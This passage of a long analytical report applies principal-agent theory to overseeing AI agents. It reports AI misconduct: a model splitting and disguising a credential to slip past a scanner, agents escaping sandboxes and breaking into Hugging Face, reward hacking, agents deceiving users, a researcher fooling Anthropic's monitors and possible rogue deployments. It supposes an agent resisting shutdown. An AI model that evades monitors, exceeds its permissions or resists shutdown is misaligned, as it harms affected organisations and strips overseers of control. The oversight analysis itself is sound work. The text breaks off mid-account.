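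The disagreement makes little difference to a company deciding whether to check an agent's work. The 40,000 invoices end up on the rented machine whether the agent wanted something or misunderstood, and Jensen and Meckling's residual loss is the same. The disagreement matters more for results that depend on motives. For example, Will's condition for preferring an inside monitor is hard to apply to a program that neither gains nor loses from what it reports.

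### Why fines and bonuses may not work

Kolt sorts the traditional remedies into incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and doubts that any of them works in the usual way on an AI agent. On incentives, Kolt quotes Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's point that robots "don't necessarily care about money". A developer could program an agent to value resources of its own, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to resolve.

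Enforcement has the same weakness. Principals can dismiss a human agent, courts can fine or imprison them, and other people can shun them. An AI agent has no obvious reason to mind any of these. Switching it off is the one sanction that still works, but an agent that valued its freedom might resist.

The people behind the agent do respond to penalties. Gabison and Xian discuss how a company might be liable for choosing an agent carelessly or failing to supervise it, and how suppliers might be liable for a defective product. A fine for the leaked invoices could persuade the invoicing company to grant narrower permissions, although no information about the fine would reach the coding agent. Gabison and Xian also warn that when several agents work together, placing all the liability on the one in charge gives nobody a reason to improve the others.

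Rewards and penalties can also directly alter an AI model during training. So principal-agent theories of incentives may describe training better than they describe a deployed agent.

### When a larger penalty means fewer audits

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies training that rewards both an AI agent and the AI that checks it. The paper calls something an incentive only if training on it makes a behaviour more likely, so the argument doesn't depend on whether either AI wants anything.

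A solver produces an answer, and an auditor decides whether to check it. The solver can give a good answer or a bad one, such as a confident guess. A bad answer brings the solver an extra gain, g, perhaps because earlier training rewarded sounding persuasive. If the auditor catches it, the solver earns less than it would have for a good answer, by an amount L. An unchecked answer earns the same as a good one. If c is the share of answers the auditor checks, the solver does better with good answers when

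c × L > g

The auditor earns R for catching a bad answer, loses F for challenging a good one, and pays k for every check. If a is the share of good answers, a check is worth, on average,

(1 − a)R − aF − k

Neither side can settle on one course of action. If every answer were good, checking would bring the auditor nothing but costs, so it would stop. The solver would then do better with bad answers, and checking would become worthwhile again. The two are in balance only when neither has a reason to change:

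share of good answers = (R − k) ÷ (R + F)

share of answers checked = g ÷ L

The penalty, L, appears only in the second formula. Suppose g is 2, L is 10, R is 8, F is 2 and k is 1. The solver gives good answers 70% of the time, and the auditor checks 20% of all answers. The table shows the new balance if the designer changes one number.

| Change | Good answers | Answers checked | Bad answers that nobody catches |
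|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 20% | 24% |
| Double the solver's penalty | 70% | 10% | 27% |
| Double the auditor's reward for a catch | 83% | 20% | 13% |
| Make checks free | 80% | 20% | 16% |

Doubling the penalty improves the solver's conduct only temporarily. The auditor finds fewer bad answers, so it checks less, and bad answers become attractive to the solver again. Their share returns to 30% because at that level the auditor does equally well whether or not it checks, and the solver's penalty doesn't affect the auditor's rewards. The designer spends half as much on checks, but slightly more bad answers get through. To make the improvement last, the designer has to change the auditor's rewards.

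The result depends on the auditor being free to check less. If the designer fixed the rate at 15%, the original penalty would be too small, since 0.15 × 10 is 1.5, which is less than 2, but the doubled penalty would be large enough, since 0.15 × 20 is 3. The Gujarat reform used a fixed rate, with colleges repeating 20% of readings however honest the auditors had become.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that the balance is generally not stable, so two systems that learn from each other may circle around it without settling. They therefore propose adjusting the rewards throughout training. To test this, they trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, as both solver and auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined to try. The auditor either accepted the program or wrote a test intended to make it fail, and the researchers ran the code to see who was right. A controller chose among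 eight sets of rewards, favouring those that led to the outcomes the researchers valued most. A correct program that the auditor accepted scored 1, a faulty one that it caught scored 0.5, and a faulty one that it missed scored −1.

With adjustable rewards, the solver's rate of faulty programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all attempts and refusals. The rate stayed at about 60% under two sets of fixed rewards and was 62% when the solver was trained without an auditor. On 400 tasks from a different benchmark, the rate was about 57% with adjustable rewards and 84% under one of the fixed schemes, but the solver with adjustable rewards declined so many of these tasks that it solved fewer overall.

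Each figure comes from a single training run, in a field where a computer can check the answers. Faulty code is also a mild form of misconduct. The experiment supports the idea that an AI agent's conduct depends on its overseer's rewards as well as its own. It didn't isolate the effect of a larger penalty, so that result remains theoretical.

### What records leave hidden

Arrow's problem of hidden action may be easier to solve for software than for people, because developers can monitor an AI agent in ways that an employer can't monitor an employee. Kolt notes that developers can design an agent to record its activities automatically, and can often read the intermediate steps it writes out while working on a problem.

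Rauba and colleagues give several reasons why hidden information is harder to eliminate. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so each agent in a group knows things the others don't. Researchers can read the numbers inside a model but usually can't work out what they mean. And an agent typically composes its explanation after making a decision, so the explanation may not match how it reached the decision.

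Someone also has to read the records. A human supervisor has limited time, and delegating a job is pointless if checking it takes longer than doing it. A supervising AI can read for longer, but it can hold only so much text, and language models tend to lose track of details in long documents. Rauba and colleagues consider the objection that better technology will let the supervisor see everything. They reply that seeing an agent's internal state is not the same as understanding its intentions, and that a supervisor who absorbed everything its agents had read would have gained nothing by delegating.

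### Agents that can be copied or rewritten

A company can run a thousand copies of the same AI model, which it can't do with a good employee. It can therefore learn something about all the copies by testing one, but Gabison and Xian report that behaviour can vary between trials even with identical instructions, which limits how much it can learn. A flaw in one copy is also likely to be in the others.

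Copying weakens the threat of dismissal as well. When the voters in Landa and Le Bihan's model fire an official, they get a different one, whereas a company that shuts down a misbehaving agent and starts another copy of the same model gets an agent with the same dispositions.

The principal can instead change the agent. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, observes that once people have found a fault in an algorithm, they may be able to correct it in a way that would be impossible with a human. This is an advantage over the employers in the economic models, who have to take their employees' characters as given. But usually only the developer can retrain a model. The invoicing company can rewrite the agent's instructions and reduce its permissions, but it has to ask the developer for help with other changes.

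Principals also have more to worry about when agents appoint other agents. Under the common law of agency, Kolt explains, an agent may appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes the principal consents, or in an emergency when it can't reach the principal. The coding agent that handed its testing to a subagent would need permission under this rule. It isn't obvious what it would mean for a program to "reasonably believe" it had permission, so a company would do better to write down which agents may delegate and to whom.

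### People overseeing machines

In the economic models, the overseer and the agent are both human, which makes supervision easier in ways the equations leave out. Baum and colleagues point out that a manager can ask a subordinate "do you see why this matters" and learn something from the answer. The subordinate has also absorbed the habits of a profession and an organisation, and a conversation can correct his misunderstandings. An overseer cannot rely on any of these advantages when the agent is an AI.

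Baum and colleagues conclude that people have to do more of the work before the agent starts, by writing down the rules, the values behind them and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. Afterwards, people should inspect what happened and revise the instructions. Reviewing every message would defeat the purpose of having an agent for correspondence, while a monthly summary would be too coarse to reveal that the agent had been slighting students. People would still intervene while the agent was working, but mainly when one of the conditions set in advance was met.

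Kolt emphasises a related problem identified by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. People acquire these systems because the systems can outperform them, then rely on people to check the systems' work. An AI overseer could keep up with an AI agent's speed and scale. Kolt calls this option promising but potentially perilous, because the overseer may share the agent's weaknesses and people who trust the arrangement may rely too heavily on both.

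### Shared blind spots

Suppose an overseer misses 10% of the faults in an agent's work, and a company adds a second overseer that is equally good. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of faults will get past both. But if the second is a copy of the first and always makes the same mistakes, it will catch nothing the first missed, and 10% of faults will still get past both.

An agent that checks its own work will correct the faults it recognises, so those that remain are mostly ones it can't recognise. An overseer that is a copy of the same model is likely to miss many of them too. Different models from one developer may also share training data and methods, and therefore some errors.

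Recent experiments have measured a related problem, whether AI judges favour answers from their own model. This bias is hard to establish because a judge might prefer those answers for being better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work showing that simple comparisons can make a preference for better answers look like bias.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how different AI judges rank the same medical answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, ranked them higher than the rest of the panel did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges seem to have been responding mainly to the answers themselves.

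*PRIMEAPE* (2026) measures how much more a judge favors a related model's answers than people do, then subtracts the same figure for six unrelated judges. Most of the results were positive, which again indicates bias. In the experiment closest to an agent at work, *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) had four AI judges rate AI agents that handled customers' complaints. Each judge gave its largest advantage to agents from its own model family, though the effect was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the others.

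Other results are weaker or mixed. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge and a LLaMA judge slightly favoured smaller models from their own families, by 3.8% and 2.6%, but a Qwen judge was 2.8% harsher on those from its own. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests how safely models respond to risks to children, found no strong pattern of judges favouring models from their own families. Bias may depend on the task, and strict criteria may leave less room for it.

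*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that judge images as well as text and found self-preference in every one. When it compared several Qwen-based models with one another, the judge tended to favour the related model in nine of the twelve pairings. This suggests that choosing a different model from the same family may not be enough to avoid the bias. Earlier work described in *Who Judges Matters* found that judges also favour models that function similarly, so choosing a model from a different developer may not always be enough either.

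All of these experiments test how judges score answers, so they don't establish that an overseer and an agent miss the same security flaw, which is the more serious worry for a company with a coding agent. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) comes a little closer, finding that AI monitors rate the same action more favourably when the context implies that they took it themselves. It also cites evidence that models may correct an error in someone else's work but leave an identical one in their own.

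This kind of lenience has the same effect as collusion, but involves no bargain. Offering the overseer more than a briber would, the theory's usual remedy, doesn't help when the overseer sees nothing to report. Adding overseers also has limits. Agarwal and colleagues expect that several auditors might each leave the work to another, or that one false alarm might set off others.

Shared blind spots also complicate the distinction between internal and external oversight. The usual tests of independence, such as pay and career, hardly apply to a program. An outside audit firm could be independent of the invoicing company in all the usual ways and still run its checks with the same model that wrote the code. The company's own monitor, if it ran on an unrelated model, might catch faults that the auditor missed. A company that hires an outside overseer needs to ask which model the overseer uses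 as well as who pays the overseer.

### Supervising an agent that knows more

Legislatures have long supervised bodies that know more than they do. The US Congress creates agencies partly because its members lack the expertise to regulate a technical field. An agency may later lose sight of its purpose or suffer regulatory capture. Caputo draws five lessons from the law that governs these agencies. He mainly considers people who use AI to help govern AI, for instance to propose the risk level at which a company must test a model more thoroughly. The lessons are also useful for other agents whose work the supervisor can't fully judge.

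A legal system can manage the trade-off between competence and control, although the balance shifts over time. The Supreme Court used to defer to agencies' interpretations of the statutes that gave them their powers, but decided in 2024 that this left agencies with too little supervision.

Another lesson is to delegate for limited purposes. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and must be especially explicit about questions of great importance. An instruction to make the invoice page load faster without moving customer data would meet a standard like this better than an instruction to improve the service. Caputo suggests that people might keep some decisions for themselves, such as those about critical risk thresholds for AI or the military use of autonomous systems.

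An overseer can partly make up for a lack of understanding by checking how a decision was made. A judge who can't tell whether a limit on a chemical is correct can still ask whether the agency considered all the evidence and gave its reasons. The law requires the agency's real reasons, not a plausible justification it thought of later. Similarly, an engineer who can't tell whether an AI agent's rewritten database query was the best one available could check that the agent had read the error logs, run the tests and explained its choice.

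This is probably the most useful of the five lessons, but the comparison is weakest here. Rauba and colleagues point out that explanations can be composed after the event, so an AI agent could satisfy the procedure without giving its real reasons. Caputo is more optimistic and suggests that methods for examining a model's internal workings and written reasoning might eventually offer more assurance than courts get from human officials. Until they do, an overseer needs to compare the agent's stated reasons with a separate record of its actions.

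Caputo's fourth lesson is to consult the people affected. Agencies normally publish a proposed rule and have to consider the public's comments, which makes the rule more legitimate and can bring in knowledge experts lack. The invoicing company's customers could usefully comment on what its agents may do with their records. They couldn't comment on each deployment, so consultation suits standing rules better than individual actions.

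Caputo argues that relying on someone more expert isn't always a mistake, because Congress would have to rebuild itself entirely to do the agencies' work. He calls his analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law doesn't fit many of the problems AI presents. One difference is that a court can strike down an agency's rule and make the agency start again, but nobody can undo the transfer of 40,000 invoices.

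## What can a company's own overseers and independent ones each see and do?

The company that develops an AI agent decides what to record, which employees may read the records, and how much to show anyone else. When a court reviews a government agency's decision, the law requires the agency to hand over its record of how it reached that decision. Few overseers of AI agents have that advantage.

Most public knowledge of internal oversight therefore comes from the developers' own accounts. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describe how the companies monitor their agents and where that monitoring fell short. All the figures are self-reported. Both companies were writing after failures and wanted to show that they had responded, so their admissions are more convincing than their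 reassurances.

### Inside the developer

OpenAI describes a model that can work alone for very long periods. When staff began to use it, it did things that OpenAI's tests had not revealed. The existing controls checked one action at a time, and the model found ways around them. In one case, a scanner blocked the model's code for containing a credential. The model responded by splitting the credential in two, disguising the pieces and having the program reassemble them as it ran, and each of these steps could look acceptable on its own.

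OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm is false. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct and missed only low-severity cases, but it gives no rates. OpenAI itself decided what counted as low severity. In one such case, an agent tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on a machine and failed only because the command timed out.

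Anthropic combines live and delayed monitoring. In its internal evaluations, a classifier (a program that sorts behaviour into categories) looks for agents trying to escape the test environment or that have unexpectedly reached the internet. When it flags an agent, it blocks the action before the action takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. A modified version runs in the riskier training environments. Other monitors read records afterwards, and Anthropic has extended these to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update had already listed further layers, including AI-assisted review of proposed code changes.

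The company admits that this work missed evaluations, especially those that other organisations ran. It watched some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of the records. Sampling is a poor way to find rare misconduct. Suppose three records out of 5,000 show an agent leaving its permitted area, and the company reviews a random 10%. The chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Reviewing half the records would raise that chance to about 88%.

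An inside monitor also sees only what the company has connected to it. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had observed no serious circumvention of safeguards since it restored access to the long-running model. By then, OpenAI agents had carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) later examined the hack. OpenAI's statement may have been accurate about the use it described, but a reader could easily have taken it to cover more than that.

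METR, an American non-profit that assesses the abilities and risks of advanced AI models, has tested Anthropic's monitors directly. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside the company playing the part of a misbehaving agent, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the researcher could plan in private, whereas an AI agent does much of its planning in writing that a monitor can read. METR concluded that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and that the models of the time would find it very hard to defeat the monitors as the researcher did.

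### Inside a business that only deploys the agent

The invoicing company is an insider too, since it runs the coding agent and is responsible for what it does. But another company trained the model, and the invoicing company knows little about how. It can't see what went wrong in the supplier's tests or whether other customers have had the same problems. Some suppliers show customers only a summary of the model's written reasoning.

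Even the records of a single job can end up in several places. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that whoever operates an AI system generally has access to all its outputs, while the provider of a tool knows only about outputs relevant to its own service. In the invoice case, the firm that rented out the machine could see that files had arrived, but not that the job was to speed up a web page. The invoicing company could reconstruct the whole sequence of events if it had kept the records.

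Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, studied how scientists in a computational biology laboratory check the work of AI agents. They argue that an overseer can intervene in time only if they know what the agent can do, can see its actions and have some control over it. In the systems they observed, builders concentrated on ways to intervene, such as approval requests, and neglected what the overseer knows and can see. The business ends up with a person who is formally in charge and takes the blame for a failure they had no realistic chance of preventing.

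One proposed remedy is for a business to make access to logs, rights to an independent assessment, and rules on keeping and disclosing data conditions of adopting an agent. Otherwise, it would depend on the supplier's goodwill after an incident. This seems right, though a small company has little power to negotiate with the developer of a leading model. A large buyer, or several small ones acting together, might do better.

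A company's overseers see even less when its agents deal with agents from elsewhere. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish three settings: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure that nobody governs as a whole. If the invoicing company's agent negotiates with a customer's payment agent, neither company can inspect both sides, and overseers at both companies may be unable to see a failure that arises between the two agents. An outside body with access to both sets of records could see more than either company's overseers.

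### What each level of access allows an evaluator to conclude

An outside evaluator with the least access can only send the agent tasks and look at the results, as a customer would. One clear example is enough to prove that the agent can do something harmful. Finding no example is much weaker evidence that it can't or won't, because the supplier's safeguards may have blocked the behaviour or the evaluator may not have found the request that triggers it.

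Rare misconduct is especially hard to rule out this way. If an agent behaves well in n independent test runs, the evaluator can only be 95% confident that its true rate of misconduct is below about 3 ÷ n. After 300 clean runs, that limit is 1%, so an agent that does 100,000 jobs a month could still misbehave in nearly 1,000 of them. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real work, and OpenAI concedes they never match it perfectly.

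With **logs and reasoning records**, an evaluator can check how the agent reached a result. Passi and Singh describe an agent that had to compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and off. It was supposed to compute an average for each fly and then average those. Instead it used one fly to represent the group, and that fly's speed happened to be close to the average. An evaluator who saw only the answer would have accepted it, as the scientists did at first.

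Reasoning records are useful only if they reflect what the model is doing. METR found that the most advanced models relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. It based this partly on the companies' statement that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Anthropic has since disclosed that it accidentally trained on the model's reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. It tries hard to avoid this because such training might teach a model to hide its real reasoning. The disclosure doesn't contradict the earlier statement, which was about intentions, but an evaluator with only the records of an agent's work could not have discovered the accident.

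**Internal documents and staff** fill some of that gap. From them, an evaluator can learn which agents the company runs, what permissions those agents hold, who reads the alerts and how often people ignore them. For its Frontier Risk Report on February and March 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and non-public information such as how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company. An evaluator could not have reached the second conclusion from queries alone, because it depends on the company's defences as well as on the model.

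Access to the **model weights**, the numbers that make up a trained model, lets an evaluator run the model with its safeguards removed, retrain it or examine its internal workings. Anthropic is using some of these methods to investigate its own incidents. It reruns the models with small changes to the environment and inspects their internal state, partly to find out whether they had detected that they were on the real internet. This access can help explain behaviour as well as describe it, but the explanation may be incomplete because, as Rauba and colleagues warned, researchers usually can't work out what the numbers mean.

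An evaluator doesn't necessarily need a copy of the weights for this work, because it could run the model on the company's computers. The weights also aren't enough to answer some questions. According to The Decoder, METR thinks independent investigators of an incident should be able to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For a more thorough investigation, METR would like someone to remove parts of the training data and see how the resulting model differs. Only a developer, or somebody with its full cooperation, could do that.

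### Access by agreement and access by law

METR has no legal powers, so it sees what companies agree to show it, which can be a lot. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic supplied a non-public document that included its internal review of its own risk report and some monitoring results. For the Hugging Face investigation, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.

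The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government but has no statutory right to test models, so it too relies on agreements with developers. Some of these agreements give it more access than a customer would get. For one cybersecurity test, the Institute used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic credits the Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, with materially improving the security of its systems.

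The developer can withdraw this kind of access. After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its pre-release models. It later resumed them and asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to practices including live monitoring and a sealed test environment. Anthropic decided when its external evaluators could work and had a large say in how they worked, although the evaluations had created real dangers and the practices look sensible.

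Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. If these aren't enough, or if it needs to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the provider's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That provision doesn't name the model's weights, so a provider might dispute a request for them.

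Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. There is little record yet of how the Commission uses these powers.

The powers may also not cover an agent that runs only inside the company that built it, because the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Anthropic, for example, has disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). METR has studied similar internal models with the companies' permission, but the body that can impose fines may have no right to ask for access.

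### Why companies refuse, and what might change their minds

Security is one of the three main reasons companies give for withholding access. It is the usual argument for limiting who can use a powerful agent, and the strongest reason for withholding weights. Anthropic also applies this reasoning internally, and since April 2026 has been reducing the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Outsiders who are denied access may therefore be subject to a rule that also applies to most of the staff.

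Having evaluators work on the company's premises and computers addresses much of this concern, because they can leave with their conclusions without taking the model. But it makes them less independent, since the company can see what they examine and can end the visit. It also works better for a small team staying a few days than for a large team staying a year.

Companies make many of the deletions in their published reports to protect **trade secrets**. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) said it had removed text that would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. METR received the deleted text, and both METR and an internal team testing the report's arguments could comment on whether each deletion was appropriate. Readers can therefore rely on METR to say whether Anthropic removed anything that would change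 the report's conclusion.

METR used a similar safeguard in the Hugging Face investigation. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from deletions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. That assurance is useful, though it also shows that OpenAI could remove material from a report about itself. It covers only what the investigators saw, not documents a company might have withheld from them entirely.

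**User privacy** is harder to work around when the agent has handled real people's letters, accounts or medical notes. The 40,000 people on the invoices would have good reason to object if an investigation passed their details to another organisation. Chan and colleagues observe that a company may choose not to store users' inputs. It then has nothing to withhold, but nobody, including its own staff, can reconstruct what happened.

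One remedy is to let evaluators search the data without reading it. Under METR's proposal for training data, evaluators would describe the behaviour they were looking for, and a classifier would search the data and count the matches. Evaluators could search customers' records the same way, with the company releasing only the counts and a few examples with the names removed. They would have to trust the classifier, so they would need to test it on cases where they already knew the answer.

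None of the three reasons justifies withholding everything. Security is a reason to withhold copies of weights, but hardly a list of incidents. A regulator can also accept a duty of confidentiality, as the AI Act requires of the Commission. When a company refuses access, it makes sense to ask which reason applies to each item, because a general appeal to security is easy to make and difficult to check.

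### Making sense of the records

An overseer who can see more of what agents do doesn't necessarily understand more of it. Passi and Singh cite a case in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents, producing a log of 7,230 words. A human reviewer could read that log in about half an hour, but couldn't read the logs of a thousand such jobs a day.

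Developers have the best chance of finding out why an agent misbehaved, because they control its training. Anthropic suspected that its incidents were partly due to faulty training tasks that let a model earn rewards by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real tasks of this kind and put it into simulated versions of recent incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated enclosure and attack other simulated systems, more so than the same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models.

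The result supports Anthropic's suspicion, but it comes from simulations and a model with unusually bad training, so it doesn't establish what caused the real incidents. Anthropic says that cheating in training is unlikely to be the only cause. Still, an outsider could not have run the experiment without the training tasks.

The same account shows that insiders misjudged evidence they already had. During a month-long freeze in spring 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, so the faulty environments stayed in use for longer. The company says its reviewers had been struggling to keep up with the number of new environments. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic also admitted that its pre-release auditing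 of finished models hadn't warned it of misalignment this severe.

Outside evaluators know less about any one company, and six days is a short time to learn how its agents work. But these evaluators can compare companies. METR drew on published reports, its own tests and incidents that developers had reported to it privately. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived users or exceeded their instructions to finish or to appear to have finished. A developer that saw only its own agents might have thought such behaviour was peculiar to one model.

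Businesses that deploy agents know things that developers and evaluators cannot easily learn. For example, the scientists in Passi and Singh's study knew that an average had to be computed separately for each fly. Similarly, a developer's monitor that detected the transfer of the invoices might be unable to determine whether the invoicing company had permitted it.

### How fast they can act, and what they can stop

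Live monitoring lets insiders act sooner than outsiders can. Anthropic's classifier acts before the agent's command runs, and OpenAI's monitor can pause a session in progress. Delayed review is much slower to catch problems. One of Anthropic's incidents went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress.

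Monitors that intervene quickly can also raise false alarms. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its safeguards conservative and has since been adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It says this hasn't weakened them, but it hasn't published figures that would let others check. A company loses work whenever a monitor stops an agent unnecessarily, so it will always have a commercial reason to make the monitor less sensitive.

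The person who responds to an alarm may also have the wrong incentives. OpenAI's monitor alerts the user, who decides whether the agent may continue. The user understands the job but is also waiting for it to finish. By the reasoning in Will's model, someone who expects to lose from a correct alarm is a poor choice to judge it. A separate security team would have less at stake but would need time to learn what the agent was supposed to be doing.

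Developers can also make larger interventions that no outside evaluator could order. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training after it saw signs of reward hacking. It froze changes to its training environments for about a month that spring, and later paused the riskier ones for several weeks. OpenAI withdrew its long-running model from staff and restored access only after testing new safeguards.

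METR judged that, in early 2026, a rogue deployment could not have survived a high-priority effort by the AI developer to shut it down. But that applies only if the developer has noticed the deployment and decided to act, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

A business that deploys an agent can revoke the agent's permissions or switch it off, which is usually what matters most in the first hour of an incident, but the business can't stop the same model from misbehaving elsewhere. Reid and colleagues add that a business can no longer act alone once its agents share an environment with other organisations' agents. It can withdraw its own agent, but not another organisation's agent that is sending it bad instructions.

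Evaluators can act quickly within their own tests. Anthropic asks its outside testers to run a live monitor that alerts a person and ends the exercise if the agent goes beyond its scope. Their other work is slower. Wijk and colleagues examined events up to 13 July 2026 and published on 26 August, more than six weeks later. METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March, appeared on 19 May. Neither METR nor the Institute can make a company withdraw a model, although a critical report may lead it to do so.

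The AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine a provider that doesn't comply. The Commission has to gather evidence and hear the provider first, which could easily take months. It can therefore act against a model that keeps causing harm, but not in time to stop an agent that needs three minutes to copy a folder of invoices.

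### Who will report bad news?

An employee who finds a serious fault in an agent may delay a product that brings in much of the company's revenue. If the fault became public, the company might lose customers or end up in court. Boeing's representatives faced similar pressures, and the concerns they raised could reach their employer without going any further.

Even so, AI developers have published a good deal of embarrassing information about themselves. OpenAI described how its model got round its controls, and Anthropic admitted that its reviewers had ignored valid warnings. In August 2026 Anthropic also disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web put the number of these chats at 133 million. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading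 of the company's document, reports that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and revised a past risk rating as a result.

These disclosures show that insiders sometimes report bad news, but not how often they fail to. The company chose when to publish and what to include, and outsiders can't count the findings it withheld. A company may also disclose a fault because it expects someone else to reveal it. An outside review would give readers more reason to trust the selection. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in the company's governance, can request an external review of the risk report but had not done so.

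Outside evaluators have no product to sell, but they may need the company's goodwill. A hired auditor depends on fees, and the Gujarat experiment showed that this can make auditors less honest. METR avoids this problem. According to its *Featured Research* page, it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it does accept access and free model use from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. If an evaluator publishes something a company considers unfair, the company may answer its next request for access more slowly, or not at all.

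Despite that pressure, METR has published its conclusion that agents at AI companies could plausibly begin operating without permission, and has reported that its researcher managed to disable Anthropic's monitors. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have written more harshly if it didn't need to return. It probably helps that METR depends on at least four developers, since losing access to one would not end its work, and the company that cut it off might attract suspicion.

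Companies can also influence what outsiders report through the scope of an investigation, without asking them to change a word. The review of the Hugging Face incident covered events through 13 July. Platformer raised the question of what the agents did after that, which was outside the review's scope and which OpenAI's own account barely discussed. There may be nothing to find, but readers who hear that independent investigators examined an incident may assume that they examined all of it.

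Public bodies depend on companies in other ways. Taxpayers fund the UK Institute, so it doesn't need fees from AI companies, but it does need them to grant access, and its government may also want them to invest in the country. The Commission can demand information, so it doesn't rely on companies' permission. However, it has a duty of confidentiality, so it may act on a fault without telling the public everything it has learned.

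### The five points compared

The table treats businesses that deploy agents separately from developers, and evaluators that rely on agreements separately from the Commission.

| | Developer's own overseers | Business that deploys the agent | METR and the UK Institute | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much they see | Potentially everything, but Anthropic reviewed only samples of many evaluations | Its own agent's actions, if it keeps records, and little about the model's training | Whatever the developer agrees to show, sometimes including internal models and documents | Documents and model access that it can demand, though perhaps not for models in internal use only |
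| How well they understand it | Best placed to find causes, but reviewers have dismissed valid warnings | Knows the task and the data, but not the model | Can compare developers, with limited time at each | Can appoint independent experts, with little record so far |
| How fast they can act | Before a command runs, where live monitoring exists, and otherwise up to months later | At once, if someone is watching | At once in their own tests, and otherwise in weeks or months | Probably months |
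| Whether they can stop it | Yes, including by withdrawing or retraining the model | Can switch off its own agent, but can't correct the model | Only in their own tests | Can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and can fine the provider |
| Whether they will report bad news | Sometimes, with commercial reasons to delay or leave things out | Uncertain, since it may take the blame | Usually free to publish, but dependent on the developer for future access | Independent of the developer, but bound by confidentiality |

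## Who discovered the AI agent incidents of 2026?

Between April and July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into systems belonging to at least five other organisations. Both developers had records of what their agents were doing but discovered each break-in only after it was over. Of these organisations, only Hugging Face is known to have noticed anything itself.

In all five cases the developer was testing the agents, without the full safeguards it applies to the versions it sells.

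### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July OpenAI resumed tests with ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) with no internet access, but all the agents had permission to install software packages from a shared internal server. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and others on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

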